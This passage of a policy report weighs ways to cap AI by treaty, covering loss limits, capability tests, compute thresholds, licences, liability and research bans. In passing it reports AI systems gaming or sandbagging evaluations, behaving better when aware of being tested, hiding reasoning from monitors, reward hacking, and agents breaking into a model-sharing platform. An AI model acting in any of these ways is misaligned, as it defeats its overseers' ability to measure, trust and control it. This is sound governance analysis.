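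A more basic problem is that loss leaves some things out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main comparison, of the losses of OpenAI's models with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o, and o1 and o3 are reasoning models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
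| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but span 22 points in capability because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most, which is what a cap has to limit. A low loss is good evidence that a model can do a lot, but an inspector can infer little from a high loss about what the finished system can't do.

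Loss is also easy to make worse on purpose. Larsen and his co-authors imagine a capable model that avoids the letter Z by giving it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. A less obvious way to cheat is to give each token containing a Z a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. If one token in a thousand contains a Z, this raises the average loss by about 0.05, enough to move a model from 0.70 to 0.75 with almost no harm to its usefulness.

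Kaplan worries about more mundane methods, which a developer could use without meaning to cheat. According to 机器之心, they include changing how training winds down, adding a second training target, and leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse score costs a company almost nothing. But to look weak on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could catch the lie.

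Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to train small models and apply far more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own way of awarding points. A flaw in even one of them can teach a model to seek points by bad means. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. The misconduct score, where lower is better, fell with model size, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

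This is weak evidence. Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. The comparison also differs from the choice a company would face under a loss limit, between a small model with very heavy reinforcement learning and a large one with less.

OpenAI has evidence for the opposite concern, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and monitors that read the reasoning catch less. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Whether a loss limit would make AI safer depends on which problem grows faster, hidden reasoning or badly designed rewards, and neither company has compared the two.

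### How much progress a loss limit would let through

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the best estimate of how much models improve over time at a fixed loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging in size from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Ivanov predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Together, these account for 90 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

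At an unchanged loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. Scores for the best open-weight models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75. If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress, and models would keep improving even if the limit never changed.

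Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold if pretraining were capped, and it could be too low or too high. During those 18 months the models' developers weren't trying to evade a limit, and they divided their effort between pretraining and everything else. Under a cap, they would put all of that effort into post-training and longer reasoning, which might raise the rate at fixed loss above 52 per cent. Or those methods might run out of easy gains once the pretrained model stopped improving. The analysis also uses release date as a proxy for everything else that changed over the period, so it can't separate the effect of better post-training from the effect of models thinking for longer before they answer.

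The study does support Pachocki on one point. Toby Ord worries about OpenAI's chart partly because it measures loss on code, and recent models have seen more code in training. Ivanov measured loss separately on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and got nearly the same result each time. This weakens Ord's objection, at least for open-weight models.

### What a treaty could rest on each measure

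Loss would work best as an early tripwire. A company could check it before starting reinforcement learning and, if it had crossed the limit, would have to stop and admit inspectors. Because companies measure loss on different scales, the first version would probably set each company a limit on its own scale, with a common text to follow. Larsen, Lifland and Westover favour a limit of roughly this kind for the next few months. They think it would do some good, but that other ways of slowing development would do more. They compare it with a promise to write a convincing safety case, which would be easier to dispute than a number.

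A treaty could use a capability index to set the main ceiling for finished systems, since the index includes whatever post-training has added. But by the time inspectors have a score, the model exists, its developer may already be using it, and a thief could copy it. The treaty would also have to specify how hard testers must try to get a high score, because the same model can score quite differently in its developer's best internal set-up and in the public one. Anthropic's charts used the best internal set-up for Claude models and the public one for OpenAI's. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls, which gives inspectors another reason to distrust a low score.

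Time horizons would suit a narrower clause about one dangerous kind of work, above all AI research. Kaplan wants companies to track how much AI speeds up that research, along with an index score and direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors. METR has tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic, with unusually good access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. A treaty inspector would need the right to show such evidence to other governments.

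A battery of tests like Hendrycks and Song's is too coarse for monitoring the most advanced models, but it could supply the legal definition that the other measures lack. Negotiators could agree on the areas of ability and the human standard in each, and set the tripwires well below the point where they expect models to meet that standard.

Every clause would also need a rule for handling uncertain measurements. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that rules based on capability need accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that need. Under a 40-hour limit, a treaty that used the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 would have banned the model, while one that used the lower end would have allowed it with 35 hours to spare. Using the upper end is more cautious, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer and will stop some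 harmless systems. Governments that won't accept this will want to limit something an inspector can count, which is why most drafts use computing power instead.

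## How would a cap on computing power work, and how long would it hold?

The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, and chips are much easier to control than software. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, points out that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it abroad and change it in an instant, which is impossible with hardware. The chapter compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to produce, and adds that auditors can count computing power with little ambiguity once they have good rules.

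Few companies make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines those processors require, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory used with them. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

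More computing power has also meant more capable AI. Scher and colleagues say that recent advances have come mainly from using more of it in training. But Aguirre admits that computing power is only a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk.

Arms treaties have used similar proxies for military danger. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1922 the main naval powers limited the displacement of their warships. Neither measure was exact, but a numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a verbal description.

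### Three sets of limits

Under Miotti's proposed treaty, states would ban every system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to show the coalition's staff the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and would check that it used only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Models trained with that little computing power have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist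 would be unlikely to reach the threshold by accident.

Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their computing use once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP for training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for running a system.

| Rule | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
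| Ban on running speeds above | No limit | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed limit |
| Lighter duties from | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with a limit on retraining |

Aguirre proposes a limit on speed because a training cap would not stop a model from working much faster than people. A system as skilled as a professional but a hundred times as fast could do more than three months of that person's work in a day. Developers can also connect many copies of a model, so the limit covers the combined speed of a system of linked networks and other software.

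The speed limit would allow an AI system to do far more than one person could, and more than most companies could. On the estimate given earlier, a model like GPT-4 needs a little under 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep pace with human thought. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would therefore allow at least 25,000 linked copies at that pace, or 250 copies running a hundred times as fast. It would allow fewer copies of a model that used more operations per token.

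### What counts towards the total

Most large training runs now use 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading of Miotti's 32-bit definition would let many developers report a total close to zero. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If two 8-bit operations were worth one 16-bit operation, a run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would be equivalent to 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, but the developer would still have to report 10²⁴.

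The proposed agreement defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights by learning or search. That includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Models that predate the agreement get a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for any later training. As worded, this limit applies to each run, not to the total across runs. A company could propose twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, one after another, and add 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to an old model. Inspectors could refuse, since each run is above the monitoring threshold, but the rule would be safer if it limited the total.

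Aguirre's accounting adds up every computation that could have changed the model's output, going back through the model's history. A fine-tuned model's total includes that of the model it started from, and a "distilled" model's total includes that of the larger model whose output it learned from. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP training one model, then uses it to write training data for a second, which takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The second model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit even though each training run was under it.

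Counting the compute used to train the models that generated a system's training data would be hard for text from the web, much of which now comes from AI. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the material. Under a literal reading, the total for a model trained on a billion web pages could include the training compute of every chatbot that wrote one of them, which no developer could work out. A usable standard would have to ignore ordinary web text and count only AI-generated data that the developer had deliberately produced or bought.

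Aguirre also doesn't count trial models that people examine and discard toward the limit. A developer could train ten models at just under the limit, keep the best and report only that one. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to limit how capable a single system can be, but it lets a company use as much computing power as it likes to find better methods.

### Models already above the line

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's treaty would forbid possessing and using such models as well as developing them, so companies would have to withdraw all of them. A researcher with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have to delete it.

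The 1922 naval treaty is a precedent for destroying what a treaty forbids. It listed warships by name, and the signatories scrapped dozens of them. But battleships are hard to hide and slow to build, whereas thousands of people may hold copies of a publicly released model. Scher and colleagues think it isn't feasible to stop people from using these models, so their proposal would limit only how much further anyone may train them.

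Their approach is more realistic, but it has drawbacks. Whoever owns the best models when the agreement begins would keep that lead, because nobody could lawfully train a rival. Developers who saw the agreement coming would also have a strong reason to finish one more large model before it began. Miotti's proposed ban on use would remove that incentive, at least for models that stay on company servers.

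### How long a forbidden run would take

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The length of a run is then

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

By this calculation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days) on 1,000 chips and about five years on 16 chips.

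| Total FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9½ months |

Scher and colleagues use more favourable assumptions for the 16-chip case (8-bit arithmetic and half the chips' rated speed) and get two years instead of five. Either way, breaking the 10²⁴ limit would be impractical for a small group with 16 chips, but a group with 1,000 could do it in a month. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost roughly $31 million, within reach of many companies and almost any government. The agreement therefore also forbids anyone to keep a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

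A violation of Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far harder to hide, because even 100,000 chips would need most of a year to reach it. But a limit that high would also allow much more capable models.

### How better methods erode the limit

A cap in FLOP holds capability steady only if methods do not improve, and they have improved quickly for as long as anyone has measured them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the training compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Scher and colleagues use a later estimate for language models of about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests and models on a single scale and estimated about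 sixfold a year.

If a level of capability takes C FLOP today, the cap is T, and methods improve by a factor g each year, the capability will fit under the cap after

years = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln g.

If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴, methods have to become a hundred times as efficient before the model can be built under the cap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes ln 100 ÷ ln 6, or about 2.6 years. It takes 4.2 years at threefold a year, and nearly nine at the older rate of 1.7 times a year.

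The example is close to real models. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says that the figure includes post-training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models "used considerably less". So if the sixfold rate held, a developer could train something like a 2026 frontier model within the 10²⁴ cap by mid-2029.

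Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, published in March 2025, would not have stopped any of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP unless his wider accounting rules raised their totals at least tenfold. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a 10²⁷ FLOP run in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods he had in mind. His limit now looks much too high if the aim is to keep general-purpose AI near human level. Aguirre expected the number to need adjusting, and he acknowledged in the same chapter that compute might one day become largely irrelevant, so that governments would have to regulate capability or risk directly.

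backslashN called the low totals "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumed, smaller and less visible clusters become dangerous sooner.

In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said "most", not "all". Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that new methods could now reach the same level with 10²⁶. Even that smaller run would need a large facility, with 10,000 H100s running for about nine and a half months. But if methods improved sixfold a year, after 2.6 years 100 chips could match that run in the same time, and they would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. backslashN is right about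 the trend, but the danger is a few years away unless the most harmful abilities need much less compute than the best Claude models do.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more people afford the operations a model needs, though it doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Together with the threefold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years.

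One reason to think that methods would improve more slowly under a cap is that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each token. It might save a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters at 10²⁵. A developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore miss some of the gains measured at the frontier. If methods improved twofold a year under the cap instead of sixfold, a hundredfold gain would take 6.6 years.

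The second is that researchers need chips to find and test new methods, and the threefold and sixfold estimates come from years when companies were adding chips as fast as they could buy them. But a ban on large runs would push talented people towards improving small ones, which few of them have had much reason to do. AI systems may also take over more of the research. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this could speed up progress even if training runs stopped growing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nobody has tried to improve AI under a cap, so any single forecast of how long one would last deserves little trust. The evidence supports little more than a range of three to nine years for a hundredfold gain.

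### Gains that a training limit misses

Even if methods don't change, training compute only loosely predicts what a finished system can do. Post-training is the clearest example, as the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 illustrates. Unlike a limit on loss, a limit on total training FLOP includes reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation the same regardless of how much ability it adds. A developer near the limit would shift its compute to wherever it added the most ability.

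Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for retraining old models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, took about 10²⁴ FLOP more to train than V3 did. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that the extra training used several times the proposed limit, so the rule would probably have blocked R1. It might not block similar models for long. If R1's extra training took 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training methods also improve sixfold a year, the same gain would take less than 10²³ FLOP after about 15 months.

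Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem or make many attempts and keep the best. This uses inference compute, which a limit on training does not restrict. Scher and colleagues see early signs in OpenAI's reasoning models that this may weaken their approach. They accept the gap because controls on running models would be more intrusive, and because they want to stop training before anyone has a model that would be dangerous to run. That argument depends on starting early, because the agreement would let owners keep any model that already exists, even one that could do serious harm when given enough time and chips.

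Aguirre's scheme covers long inference better. The chapter applies the 10²⁷ FLOP limit to all the computation used to produce an output, including running the model, although the appendices mention only training. Under the stricter reading, a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would have 10²⁶ left for any one answer. At the maximum speed, it would use that up in less than twelve days.

Copying from a stronger model is harder to control. A small model trained on a large one's answers can gain much of its knowledge with a fraction of the compute. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose counts only the compute used to train the small model, and it leaves dozens of larger models available to copy. Inspectors could detect copying in training runs above 10²² FLOP, where they see the data, but not in smaller runs. Aguirre's rules also count the compute used to train the larger model,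 but this matters only when that total is close to his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Copying DeepSeek-R1, for example, would add only 0.4 per cent of the limit to a developer's count.

Copying also makes the Claude figures harder to interpret. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the Opus model's training total leaves out compute it benefited from, and a developer with no larger model to copy would need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

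All of these limits apply to a single model, but most of a developer's compute goes to other work. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and development, and by the company's estimate less than a third went on serving customers. Research and development includes training runs for released models and thousands of experiments, most of them presumably far below any proposed limit. Those experiments produce better methods, which would make a cap on single runs less effective over time, and the cap would leave much of this work unrestricted.

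### Keeping the limit tight

The simplest way to keep the limit effective is to lower it over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally favour low thresholds that countries would revise as methods improve. Miotti's yearly reviews might be too slow. If methods improve sixfold a year, a limit that was right at one review would be six times too high by the next. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

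To keep up with sixfold annual progress, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. A single H100 could exceed the three-year limit in about four and a half months. After five years the limit would be 1.3 × 10²⁰, which is less than AlphaFold needed. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

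Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that developers trained lawfully under the old one, unless governments ban their use too. So revision can keep a cap effective for a few more years, but each reduction applies the rules to more people whom there is less reason to regulate.

McCandlish proposes a lower threshold that would trigger oversight instead of a ban, so setting it too low would do less damage than setting a ban too low. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it backed California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the higher threshold can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. McCandlish also wants regulators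 to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. That is sensible, but both are hard to measure, which is why compute was attractive as a measure.

A limit on running speed would cover some of what a training limit misses, especially large numbers of agents working together, but it would also weaken over time. Scher and Thiergart note that developers can adopt a more efficient way of running models without waiting for the next training run. If a model came to need a tenth as many operations per token, Aguirre's limit would allow ten times as many copies. Regulators would also have to decide which copies belong to one system. A thousand agents that read and edit the same files probably do, while two customers' separate chats clearly do not.

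In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, the rule cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of the total, and serving customers then takes 51 per cent. Companies would log each job their chips ran, and Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. The rule would cover small experiments that a cap on individual training runs would miss. But it would only slow progress, and a company that doubled its number of chips could double its research without changing the share, so the rule would work best alongside a ceiling on computing power.

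The remaining option is to restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. If a ban cut the yearly improvement in methods from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold gain would take more than eleven years instead of 2.6. A single discovery could still shorten that time. By one calculation that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the slower rate, another advance of that size would shorten the eleven years by almost five.

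## What could licences, liability and research bans add?

None of the compute caps described so far would stop someone who worked out how to train a dangerous model with 10²³ FLOP, so the drafts add other controls. Licences require a developer to prove something before it acts, and liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. Research bans are meant to prevent anyone from discovering how to train a dangerous model with so little compute.

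### Licences

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. It would send all frontier development through a single international body and ban some kinds of AI. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take even more political will than his own. *A Narrow Path* also relies on national regulators that are reasonably independent of politicians, which would be hard to arrange in China.

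A later brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes a licensing scheme that one country could adopt alone. Governments that already run AI safety institutes would turn them into regulators, which would issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
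| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Show that the modified model still meets the safety rules; approval is automatic if it is not significantly more capable |

The threshold for a compute licence is equivalent to about 100 H100s at their rated speed, which would cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. A cluster that small would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The licence would mainly help to spot a customer who rented many such clusters at once.

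Application licences deal with part of the wrapper problem. A company that turned a licensed chat assistant into a much more capable agent would have to apply again. But the company would presumably be the first to judge whether its changes were significant, and it would have a reason to decide they were not.

A safety board would set the thresholds and could order any model or application shut down. Developers who broke the prohibitions could lose their licences, have their systems deleted and face prosecution. Some prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems or be able to escape their designated environment. Nobody could develop a system with dangerous abilities without a safety case, a documented argument that the system won't use them.

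Aguirre's licences depend on his three properties. The developer of an agent strong in all three would need approval for a safety plan before training, and would then write a safety case showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. The case would also have to cover security against theft, human control, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use. Authorities in each country where people could use the model would decide whether to allow it. People can run a model with public weights anywhere, so on a literal reading its developer would need approval from every country that had such an authority.

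Aguirre would eventually build the licence into the hardware. A chip would perform a set amount of computation and then need new permission to continue, so the regulator could switch a model off by withholding it.

The hardest part of the procedure is justifying the probability of failure that Aguirre asks for, because testing can support only modest claims. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. An agent that does a million similar tasks a day might still fail 300 times. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those would prove little if the model could tell that it was being tested. Until someone finds better evidence, a regulator will have to accept weak evidence or reject nearly all applicants.

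Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) argues that licensing would be impractical and anti-competitive, but supports binding standards and a dedicated regulator. The competition objection has some force even at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, could complete a training run of that size in under ten months, and it would have far fewer lawyers than Google to handle licensing. Licences for AI applications could affect much smaller firms, including some that had never trained a model.

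### Strict liability

Setting up a regulator takes years. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. He would therefore begin with liability, which courts could apply without detailed technical standards.

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system normally has to show that someone was at fault. Fault is hard to prove when nobody fully understands how the system works and several companies helped to build it. Aguirre would class creating and operating a system high in all three properties as "abnormally dangerous", much as American law treats transporting explosives. The victim would then have to show only that the system caused the harm.

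Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full sum from any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost. A cloud company that hosted someone else's agent might have to pay for all the harm the agent caused, so it would have good reason to ask for safety evidence before renting out its chips. Ordinary users would not be liable.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and victims could prove fault in one case out of five. The developer would expect to pay $20 million a year under fault-based liability and $100 million under strict liability. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would save the developer $10 million a year under fault-based liability and $50 million under strict liability. A company that cared only about money would therefore buy the safeguard only under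 strict liability.

This incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that might cause $5 trillion of damage can lose at most 1 per cent of that amount, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre would therefore make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He would also let a judge order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system before it did any harm. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and that they require regulation.

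A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by qualifying for one of several "safe harbours". For most of them, it would argue in a safety case that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, and an agency or an accredited auditor would decide whether to accept the case. This would give companies a reason to sell AI systems that advise people instead of agents that make the decisions.

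Developers of systems that use little compute could also qualify for a safe harbour, and would need only to provide credible compute figures. The threshold must be at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so it could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for running the system. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts the training compute of most 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right and the threshold were set at its maximum, Anthropic could have avoided strict liability for many of them by reporting its compute, as long as it ran them slowly enough and Aguirre's wider accounting rules did not raise the totals above the threshold. The threshold would have to be much lower to exclude the systems Aguirre is worried about from the safe harbour.

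### A ban on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives distributed training as an example of the second kind. Distributed training splits one run between chips in different places. The proposed agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. If 63 owners could link their chips and train as efficiently as a single cluster, their roughly 1,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a month without any inspector seeing them.

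Member states would make the restricted research illegal. They would try to keep the list of banned topics narrow, with explicit exceptions for AI built for a particular application, such as driving a car. Work on software that spots tumours would presumably remain legal. The coalition could later restrict other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Each country would enforce the ban on individuals under its own law. A state that pursued superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually other countries might act to disrupt the project.

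The steady and sudden gains in efficiency described earlier are two reasons for the ban. Scher and colleagues also worry that researchers might find a way to build powerful AI without deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's models. They expect such a method would need far less compute, so it might go undetected under a treaty that relied on counting chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that restricting AI research is necessary because AI would keep improving under a compute limit alone. They agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but point out that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that the United States restricts the publication of nuclear research.

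The comparison with nuclear weapons supports a research ban only up to a point. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, but someone who reads about a better training method can try it the same day on chips they already own. This is a reason to want a ban, but it also makes one harder to enforce. AI methods are also less specialised than bomb designs. A technique that halves the cost of training a general chatbot may do the same for a hospital's model.

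Scher and colleagues expect the ban to be somewhat broad within AI but to do negligible damage outside it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. That limits how many people would lose some freedom, but "negligible" seems optimistic given that so many other sciences now use the same methods.

The ban could also hinder safety research. People who study why models misbehave often have to train and alter them, and what they learn can make models more capable. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after meeting conditions such as years of success in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. A ban broad enough to stop every dangerous line of work might therefore delay the results needed to lift it. That delay may outweigh the ban's benefits if the cap is meant to last only two or three years,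 but a cap meant to last decades probably needs some limit on research.

### Limits on what a company does with its models

A rule can also allow a model but forbid one use of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a small example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. Amodei said the wait could get longer over time.

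*AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the shorter period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considers a generous assumption.

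On that assumption, 14 days per generation would add at most 84 days. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful but still only a delay. Both figures are upper limits, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which may matter more than the wait.

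Rules about activities can cover work that a compute cap misses, such as thousands of small experiments. But they must define the forbidden activity, and Anthropic's definition depends on what the research is "aimed at". Suppose an engineer asks a new model to fix a fault in the program that assigns jobs to chips, and the repair leaves a tenth more computing power for training. The repair would speed up progress even though its aim was maintenance.

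A company can escape a research ban based on aims by describing its work differently, while a ban based on effects would cover almost everything an AI company does, including much of its safety research. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit the share of compute spent on capabilities would have the same problem, because auditors would have to classify each computing job. A workable law would probably list activities, such as designing training methods or generating training data, and put the burden of proof on the company when a project has mixed purposes.

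ControlAI's proposed ban on AI systems improving other AI systems is simpler because it has no time limit and applies regardless of intent. Taken literally, though, it would stop a model from finding a security flaw in another model. A regulator would soon have to grant exceptions, and would still need to define capabilities work.

### What lawmakers have drafted

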